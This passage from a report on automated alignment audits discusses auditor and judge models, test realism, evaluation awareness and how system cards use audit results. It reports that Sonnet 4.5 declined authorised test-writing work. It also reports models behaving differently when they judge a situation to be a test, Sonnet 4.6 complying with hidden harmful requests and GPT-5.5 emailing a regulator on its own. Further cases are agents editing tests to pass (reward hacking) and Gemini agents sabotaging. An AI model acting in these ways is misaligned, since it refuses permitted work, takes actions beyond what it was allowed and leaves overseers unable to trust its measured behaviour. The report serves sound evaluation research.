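| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

The target model both selects the auditor's messages and judges the final realism win rate, so it is not a held-out evaluator. The auditor may have learned what that model rates as realistic. But two other models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also found that targets voiced less suspicion, which suggests that at least some of the improvement is real.

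The method changed the tests in other ways besides making them more realistic, so the last column does not show that realism makes most models behave worse. The audits became longer and less blunt. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work. Many of GPT-5.5's high scores had come from drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, that it took when it found wrongdoing and could reach nobody in charge. The realistic audits did not create that situation.

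GPT-5.5's own criticism also led the auditor away from its assigned goal. It took the goal into account in about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. On a scale from 0 to 1, adherence to the seed fell from 0.88 to 0.73. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a study of Gemini agents in which a more realistic environment and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage to nearly zero. Some of the sabotage in the less realistic version may have been a response to the nudges.

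There is also a tradeoff between realism and searching harder. Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the auditor 235 turns instead of 30, spread across several versions of each conversation, at roughly the cost of critique refinement. The most concerning version scored higher than the critique-refinement audits but was much less realistic. Choosing the highest-scoring version can also favour versions that the judge mistakenly scored too high, and nobody had checked the concerning-behaviour scores against human labels.

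### Deployment information without scoring criteria

A designer can give a generator information about the deployment without telling it how the evaluator will score the test. Kissane and colleagues filled their library with real prompts, tools and code, and put the rules for counting a reward hack in the judge's prompt. They did not vary the auditor's access to those rules, so the experiment supports providing deployment information but does not test whether hiding the rules helps.

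Their rules illustrate how withholding information can waste an attempt. The judge did not count a reward hack if the user permitted it or pressed the target to get the tests passing by any means. The seeds included instructions for the auditor to try other wordings if the target behaved well, but did not mention this exception. An auditor that turned to pressure could therefore get the target to edit the tests and still receive no credit. The designer could tell the auditor that the user must not permit the edit or press for it, and still withhold the rest of the judge's prompt.

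Wahi encountered a similar mismatch. The optimiser's instructions allowed it to add three examples at a time, but a fixed check rejected any change that added more than one. Two of the 13 blocked changes fit this pattern. Wahi recommends telling each component which fixed rules apply to it. A limit on the number of examples gives the optimiser little to exploit, because staying within it does not raise the score.

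At the bank, the generator could receive the agent's real tool definitions, the layout of the account records and samples of ordinary customer messages. It would not need the judge's questions or Adler's balance. Whether to share the agent's system prompt is harder to decide. If that prompt forbids disclosing a balance before an identity check, sharing it would make the simulated setting realistic but also reveal much of what the judge will look for.

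### How system cards use automated audits

Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It later handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that Petri would be independent of any AI developer.

Anthropic has used test results to compare models and to support wider claims about safety. It described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model so far on its automated behavioural audit, with better scores than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four arguments that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, one of which is based on the alignment assessment. The limitations it lists include the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

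In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests. It kept the rating at low in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

Developers have reported more evaluation awareness in their newest models. OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity as well as its words. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge found that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped one of its choices. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's card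 gives little or no indication of how the model's behaviour changed or by how much.

Kissane and colleagues varied the realism of the same scenarios and measured the target's behaviour each time. Their method suits this question better than comparing transcripts with and without signs of awareness, which would not settle it because the scenarios that raise suspicion probably differ in other ways.

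A low audit score may be due to awareness, but the auditor may also have refused to write some tests or written weak ones. Sonnet 4.5, one of the two auditors in the Petri 2.0 comparison, had declined some authorised test-writing work at the UK AI Security Institute. Anyone relying on a system card should check whether it reports how many audits were planned, how many the auditor refused and how many the judge refused to score.

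Ahlqvist and colleagues excluded 32 of Petri's 181 seeds before testing, partly because some triggered content filters. When a judge refused to score a seed under one method, they dropped that seed from every method in the comparison. The main comparison still covered at least 147 of the remaining 149 seeds, so judge refusals could not have affected it much.
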